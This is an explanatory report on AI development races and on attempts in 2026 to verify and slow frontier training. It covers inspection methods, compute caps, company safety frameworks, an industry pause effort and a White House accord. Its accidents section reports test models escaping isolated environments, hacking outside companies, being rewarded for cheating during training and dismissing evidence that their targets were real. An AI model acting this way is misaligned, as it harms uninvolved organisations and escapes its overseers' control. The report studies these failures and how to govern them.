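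Inspectors could check a training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it on computers that both sides trusted. The developer would keep its code, data and intermediate versions of the model for this purpose. Large violations would be much easier to catch than small ones. If 1% of the parts were false, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if only 0.1% were false, the chance would be 26%. A skilled cheat might also prepare code and data that passed the test.

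AI inspections might expose fewer secrets than the nuclear inspections that the Soviet Union refused in 1946. A sealed computer could test a model and report only whether the model complied with the agreement. But each side would have to trust the computer and every chip inside it, including chips from a rival's suppliers.

Much of this equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could evade checks built into or attached to chips until engineers made substantial progress. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) described a small group of engineers still working on such technology. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence could start sooner, but they may fail if only a few loyal people know about a violation. David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause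 training now would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, which would make an agreement much easier to accept.

Evaluators inside companies could see plans and unreleased models that no sensor would reveal. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Companies in the White House accord have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

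Companies may still control what such evaluators can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their main conclusions but removed most of the evidence they found most informative, because it might have helped competitors. Rivals therefore have to trust the evaluators' judgement without seeing that evidence. An agreement could reduce this problem by letting each company choose some of the evaluators who inspect its competitors, though that would increase the risk of leaks.

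Verification would have two gaps even if the equipment worked. The system that Baker and colleagues describe covers work on thousands of chips over several months, so it might not detect someone running a stolen model on a small number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that highly capable AI might help a cheating party defeat the checks. Verification may therefore be most reliable before the most dangerous systems exist.

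For now, AI is easier to inspect than pathogens, because large training runs need so many chips, but much harder to inspect than ozone-depleting chemicals. It may eventually become about as easy to inspect as nuclear weapons. Hatz cites an earlier study by Baker, which argues that this is possible if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the inspection methods in time.

### Why limits on computing power may leak

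Because inspectors can count chips, many proposed rules limit the computing power used for training. Such limits may not be enough on their own, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. According to a blog post by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26-operation model, though future models would be much bigger. A rule covering only models above that threshold, which California uses to define a frontier developer, would have missed that model.

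*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that algorithms become roughly three to four times as efficient each year. At the lower rate, a developer limited to 10^26 operations could in two years train a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^26 operations today. To stop capabilities from rising, regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. Before long, the limit would apply to many smaller companies and universities, and inspectors would have far more sites to check.

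Training with more resources also doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not much better than smaller ones such as GPT-5.

The leak may be smaller than these calculations suggest. Many improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. For example, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates that the transformer, the design behind most language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. A limit on training would therefore deny developers some of the benefit of future methods, though they would keep any gains that appear below the limit.

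Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. If labour stayed the same, a 90% cut in that computing power would slow progress by about 65%. The analysis therefore supports restricting computing power for research as well as for final training runs.

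Dean and Larsen propose such a rule. Companies would log all their computing work, separate capabilities research from other uses and publish the share of each, perhaps every two weeks, after an independent audit. In an accompanying post, they roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an explosive rise in AI capabilities by a year. They think that a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to build a more lasting agreement.

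Companies and auditors would have to agree on what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather include some harmless work than miss research that speeds up AI. A strict definition would be harder to evade but could restrict safety research that needs the same experiments.

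Even a small measurement error could hide a lot of research. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to cheat, but estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If a company had a million chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 6% of them could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, almost twice California's threshold.

Developers could instead limit what their models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms reduce this loss, so a developer could not use them to get around the limit, as it could with a limit on operations. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss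 does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable while staying within the limit.

### What the nuclear analogy can support

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* dates the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to mid-2023, when academics, companies and political leaders proposed one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for binding AI rules with inspections. Critics in Hatz's review object that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, software is hard to monitor, and institutions move too slowly. Hatz accepts that these differences are significant but still finds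 the comparison useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches have failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss, though none of this is evidence that a copy of the IAEA would work.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that IAEA inspectors have relied partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find secret programmes, and that powerful states can protect themselves and their allies from penalties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that most assessments consider the agency remarkably successful. Both can be right, since a treaty can keep most countries from building a weapon without stopping the most determined ones. That record is less reassuring for superintelligence, because a single violation might cause a catastrophe.

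The difficulty of measuring AI is a stronger objection. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that a copy of the IAEA could have the same institutional form but lack the knowledge that makes nuclear safeguards work. An AI agency could count chips, but nobody could yet tell it which models were too dangerous to build. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues for IAEA-style oversight, says the designers of such a system would have to specify what inspectors should certify, what should trigger closer scrutiny and how the response should escalate. It adds that states, not the IAEA, control nuclear exports, and that an AI agency would likewise depend on governments to restrict the supply of chips.

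The bargain behind the nuclear regime may be even harder to copy for AI. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. In Hatz's account, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal would share the benefits of AI with countries that regulate it and restrict key supplies to countries that don't. This could attract countries that depend on foreign chips or models, but it offers much less to the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would therefore be better suited to stopping dangerous AI from spreading than to slowing the leading countries.

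The treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles are a closer precedent for a slowdown between the leaders, since both sides gave up something similar and could check the other's compliance. Those treaties came only after each superpower could destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that even the NPT became possible only then. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they agree on what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

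## How developers have behaved under competition

An agreement among developers is worthwhile only if competition makes them less careful. Companies' conduct up to the summer of 2026 offers many signs that they put speed ahead of caution, but it is much harder to show that competition was the reason.

### Testing times, release dates and safety reports

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days to examine new models, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

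Windows Central reports that a person familiar with GPT-4's testing said it revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. A one-week test might have missed them. The same article recalls an earlier claim that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, before its safety team had tested the model.

This evidence comes from anonymous sources and concerns only one company. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that the Financial Times drew on eight people, some of them staff and some outside testers. The comparison with GPT-4 also sets a high standard, because that model was much more capable than anything OpenAI had released before and the company had few ready-made tests for it. By 2025 OpenAI had automated many tests and could reuse earlier work. OpenAI says it gives outside testers early versions of its models, including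 some with fewer safeguards, so testing is not always limited to the last few days before a release. But an early version may lack abilities that later training adds.

Gaps between releases are easier to observe. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o 14 months later. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, GPT-5.1 about three months later, and GPT-5.2 four weeks after that. Rivals' launches also came close together. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Shortly before GPT-5.2 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT.

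These dates are good evidence that the companies watch one another, but weak evidence about safety. Companies decide what to call a new model, and several of these releases were updates to existing models. Frequent small updates can be safer than rare large ones, because each introduces fewer untested changes.

Some developers have published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, initially as an experimental model, and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a report about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. A late report prevents outsiders from checking the tests while people are already using the model, though it doesn't prove that the tests themselves were late. The timing of reports has also become a weaker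 sign of competitive pressure since January 2026, when California began requiring large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, because a company may now publish on time to comply with the law.

### Staff and computing power

The share of resources that goes to safety would be a better measure, but companies do not regularly publish comparable figures, and safety work is hard to separate from product work. The 5% in Gan's model is an assumption.

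In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence and publicly pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune reported soon afterwards that the team had never received the promised share. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, said the team had struggled to get computing power for its research. These accounts suggest that other work took priority over safety research at OpenAI, but they do not show whether this was because of competition with rivals or the ordinary demands of a fast-growing business.

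Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in the spring of 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work by early summer.

### What outside graders found

The most systematic comparison is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades by subject come from a summary by the Future of Life Institute:

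| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Other six companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ to F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | C- to F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- to F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | All F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ to F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ to D- |

All nine companies did badly on existential safety, the subject most relevant to the danger from superintelligence. Even the best of them did much better at sharing information than at planning for AI they might not be able to control.

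The three highest-graded companies are also among the leaders in capability, so leading does not seem to require being the most careless. This fits the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which each team knows only its own strength and the weak teams take the risks. But the leaders also have more money and face more public scrutiny, and either could explain their better grades even if there were no race.

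The grades are judgements, and reviewers could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute is also not neutral, since it organised a well-known 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The index's evidence stops before the accidents that came to light in July, and it depends partly on what companies choose to reveal. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies first answered the institute's survey in the previous edition.

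The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits. Some had made restraint depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system began to erode before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

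### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's first safety framework, in 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* instead makes release depend on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

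Under the conditions OpenAI set itself, it must confirm rigorously that the rival has done this, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 60%, OpenAI could lower its own to just above 60%, provided that people seeking dangerous help would gain little because they could already get it from the rival.

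Two developers with this clause could not drive each other to weaken their safeguards, because each would have to keep its own stronger than the other's. But a third developer without such a rule could lead both to weaken theirs towards its own level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI kept the framework, and in May 2026 still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

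Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which PC Gamer quotes, required the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the safety procedures those models called for. Anthropic dropped that requirement when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant so far.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Its public explanations were blunter. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors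 are blazing ahead", and in a statement quoted by Firstpost the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's current promises depend on its position relative to its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
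|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors at this level have strong safeguards | Delay as needed until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
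| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row describes the race that critics fear, and it is the one case in which Anthropic has not bound itself. The second row resembles a player's strategy in an assurance game, but it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals' precautions. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

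In return, Anthropic took on duties that apply whatever its rivals do. It must publish regular reports on the risks of its models and have outsiders review some of those reports. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments.

These clauses are the most direct evidence that competition affects safety policy, because a company weakened a promise and named its competitors as a reason. But a company can loosen a rule without changing its behavior, and one that wanted looser rules for other reasons could use competition as an excuse. Anthropic also had a technical reason for part of the rewrite, having concluded that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid.

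### The test accidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models obtained limited private data and credentials there and also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Customer data was unaffected. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

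OpenAI did not learn of the breach until about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The company traced the accident to several failures. Its training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and the models rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. It already had systems for monitoring models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

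Staff had also seen warning signs in late May, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not learn how significant they were. OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about and restarted the tests within days, before it understood the wider problem.

OpenAI does not name haste or competition as a cause. Either haste or a misjudgment of the danger would explain the missing monitors and the quick restart. The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, could not settle the question. They spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved, and their terms excluded the company's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat.

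OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. One organisation lost credentials, and a database holding several hundred rows of its real data was exposed. In another case, a model put malicious software online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

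Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other about whether the machines could reach the internet. Neither checked the connections properly beforehand or watched the tests as they ran. At first, Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, it also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real.

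That later account comes closest to a finding of haste. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than it could check them. It suspects that flaws in these environments contributed to the accidents. Competition was not necessarily the reason for the haste, since a company without rivals would also want better models sooner. Anthropic had noticed the problem before it knew of the accidents. It froze changes to the environments for about a month in April, found faults in more than 10% of them, and fixed those faults before using the affected environments again.

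Meta and Google had accidents as well. CNN's August 2026 report *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* describes Meta's, and The Indian Express's September report *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* describes Google's. When four rivals make similar mistakes, the industry probably has a common weakness. That weakness could be competitive pressure or a shared testing method, since measuring a model's hacking skills usually requires switching off some of its safeguards.

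Nobody has made public a decision behind these accidents that rivalry explains as clearly as it explains Uber's disabled emergency brake.

### People who resigned

Former employees can describe pressures that company reports leave out. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who also left OpenAI that year, later described the industry as stuck in "a really bad equilibrium", in which a developer that wants to be responsible can still lose to others that cut corners. Leike's complaint, unlike Adler's, could also apply to a company with no competitors.

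The warnings became starker in 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, said that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shared the concern about extinction but judged current models low-risk. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

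David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' October 2026 article *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*.

Employees who resigned over safety concerns knew more about their companies than outsiders do, and some gave up well-paid jobs. But their resignations are weak evidence of how common those concerns were, because employees who were satisfied with the safety work had no such reason to leave. Leaving also doesn't always reduce competitive pressure. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and their company is now one of OpenAI's closest rivals.

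Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks the companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Investors who expect fast growth could push a company to move quickly even if its rivals slowed down.

### Restraint under competition

Companies have also held back despite competitive pressure. Anthropic finished an early version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude followed in March 2023. Anthropic's decision did not stop OpenAI from releasing a chatbot, but this is weak evidence about whether rivals respond to caution, because the public did not know about the decision.

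Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by August 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had held back models, and OpenAI had begun to pause some training. Siegler also lists less flattering explanations. The companies might want to keep newcomers out, cut their spending before selling shares, or be short of computing power. A withheld model is therefore better evidence of restraint if the company was able to serve it to customers and expected to profit from doing so.

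Rivals have also copied one another's precautions, as the idea of a race to the top predicts. Anthropic published the first of the major safety frameworks in September 2023. OpenAI followed within three months, Google DeepMind in 2024 and Meta in 2025. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic began its search for accidents two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and later agreed to an investigation by METR, which had already examined OpenAI.

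Legal deadlines partly explain why companies have published fuller safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found them doing so as American and European rules were about to take effect, though many of the frameworks lacked measurable limits or independent audits. Companies can also copy each other's escape clauses. In 2025, OpenAI made some of its safeguards depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic did something similar less than a year later.

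Moonshot, a Chinese company trying to catch up with the leading American developers, accepted a worse test result for the sake of safety. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The sacrifice was modest. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement it could have had, and most customers probably don't choose a model for its ability to attack computers. Moonshot also later released the model's weights, so anyone with the skill and equipment can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

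### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need to observe the same companies building the same models without rivals. They can't, and the available substitutes all mix the effect of competition with other influences on developers' behavior.

One way to look for the effects of competition is to compare a company with its own past. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for much longer than o3, and it had fewer close rivals when it tested GPT-4. But between the two tests it also gained experience, better tools and hundreds of millions of users, any of which could have changed how long it tested. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that work on responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment. Fierce competition could explain that gap, but a similar gap could appear in any industry whose product spreads faster than people learn to manage it.

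AI developers might still rush without rivals. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after the rival German program had ended. A lone AI developer would still have investors, ambitious staff and a wish to earn money sooner. It might test for longer because nobody could overtake it, or take less care because its customers had no alternative.

A rival's unexpected launch is the closest thing to an experiment on whether competition shortens testing. If a company had already scheduled its tests and then cut them short after a competitor released a better model, experience or better tools would not easily explain the change. The weeks after Gemini 3's release in November 2025 would be a good period to examine. Only the companies have the original schedules, any requests for more time, and managers' reasons for refusing them. METR's terms at OpenAI did not cover such records, but a future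 accident investigation could request them.

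## The attempt of 2026 to slow development together

On 12 September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Eleven weeks later, two of the companies had paused some training and all four had signed a safety accord, but new models were still coming out every few weeks. The episode tests whether real companies will hold back together with their rivals, a question to which theoretical models and experiments could only suggest an answer.

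### Earlier calls for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to the laboratories' lack of confidence that the others would stop too. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

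In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Researchers would have had little to study, as if trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But a pause could have served other purposes, such as giving engineers time to work on ways to check that rivals had slowed down. Most of that work does not require dangerous models.

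By June 2026 Anthropic had moved closer to the letter's position. In an essay that Felstead discusses, the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Those are the preferences of a player in an assurance game. The company added that an agreement would have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the count later reached 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. They warned that AI capabilities might soon exceed anyone's ability to understand or control them, while every company and country faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort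 to develop tools to deliberately pace automated AI research.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing did not commit their employers to anything. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it helped create common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. Common knowledge can be enough to change behaviour in an assurance game, though not in a prisoner's dilemma.

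OpenAI acted first. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. By 9 September, OpenAI wanted someone to slow the whole race, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

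### Four companies in nine hours

Amodei published his essay on the morning of Saturday 12 September. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow development. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a large group of agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

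He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
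3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm it. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability.

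Amodei's own figures suggest that an agreement among democracies could not gain that much time. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. In November he estimated that the lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If China did not join, companies could gain at most about a year, and they would have to give up their whole lead to do it.

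Berkowitz records how the other three leaders responded. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

Altman's support was the most specific. He said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety had to determine how fast the company moved and that OpenAI would not go public that year. Later that month he asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards. None of the three replies to Amodei included a limit on speed.

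The leaders also had political reasons to agree. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and some legislators were calling for immediate action on AI. Berkowitz suggests that voluntary restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

### The response from Washington

President Trump rejected a slowdown. His administration did not want the United States to lose its edge over China. ABC News listed his resistance among the main obstacles to a slowdown, along with the profit motive and competition at home and abroad.

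David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when companies shape rules to serve themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Sacks also opposed protecting the companies from antitrust law if they agreed to slow down together.

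Daring a developer to slow down alone is a poor test of whether it sincerely wants everyone to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a sincere developer loses by slowing alone, so it would refuse just as a bluffing one would. Accepting the dare would be more informative, because a bluffer has little reason to make a real sacrifice.

### Why competition law matters

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition. But they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. If car makers agreed to build fewer cars, for example, they could all charge more. An agreement between AI companies to stop developing and releasing models would similarly limit output.

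The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until they can meet agreed safety thresholds. The companies could organise this in several ways:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. The legal risk is low because the companies have not agreed on anything.
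- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is harder to defend, because one company's failed test holds back another company's product.
- The companies sign a formal agreement with one another. A court might condemn this outright.

Commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties make a slowdown reliable by giving each company a reason to trust the others, but a plaintiff could use all of them to prove an illegal cartel agreement.

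Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI companies more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the companies' transactions. But company lawyers may not want to test this in court. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to. A promise by the Trump administration not to prosecute would therefore have removed only part of the legal risk.

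Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of steps a company takes alone, such as pausing its own training. Companies could also slow down without an agreement by watching and matching one another, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though a court might still infer an agreement if their executives had discussed the idea beforehand. Antitrust law is a much greater obstacle to a binding promise about speed.

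Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by requiring developers to stop when their models reach defined capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considered this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also publish guidance on safety agreements, and they have opened an inquiry into their rules on collaboration between competitors.

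### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. No Chinese or European developer signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that frontier developers should have:

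1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

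The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these measures law, but it creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord also does not limit the speed of development. This made it legally safer, since competitors can defend common audit standards much more easily than a joint limit on output. But it also left each company with as much reason to race as before, so Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow them down.

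People who disagreed about pacing could therefore all support the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Basu also notes that the New York Times reported on the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committees would have to catch such failures.

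Some companies would have to change more than others. Anthropic had already promised to let in outside evaluators, but xAI had failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index in July. If xAI hires a capable auditor and acts on the findings, the accord will have improved safety at one of the companies that most needed it, even without slowing anyone down.

### Pauses and proposals

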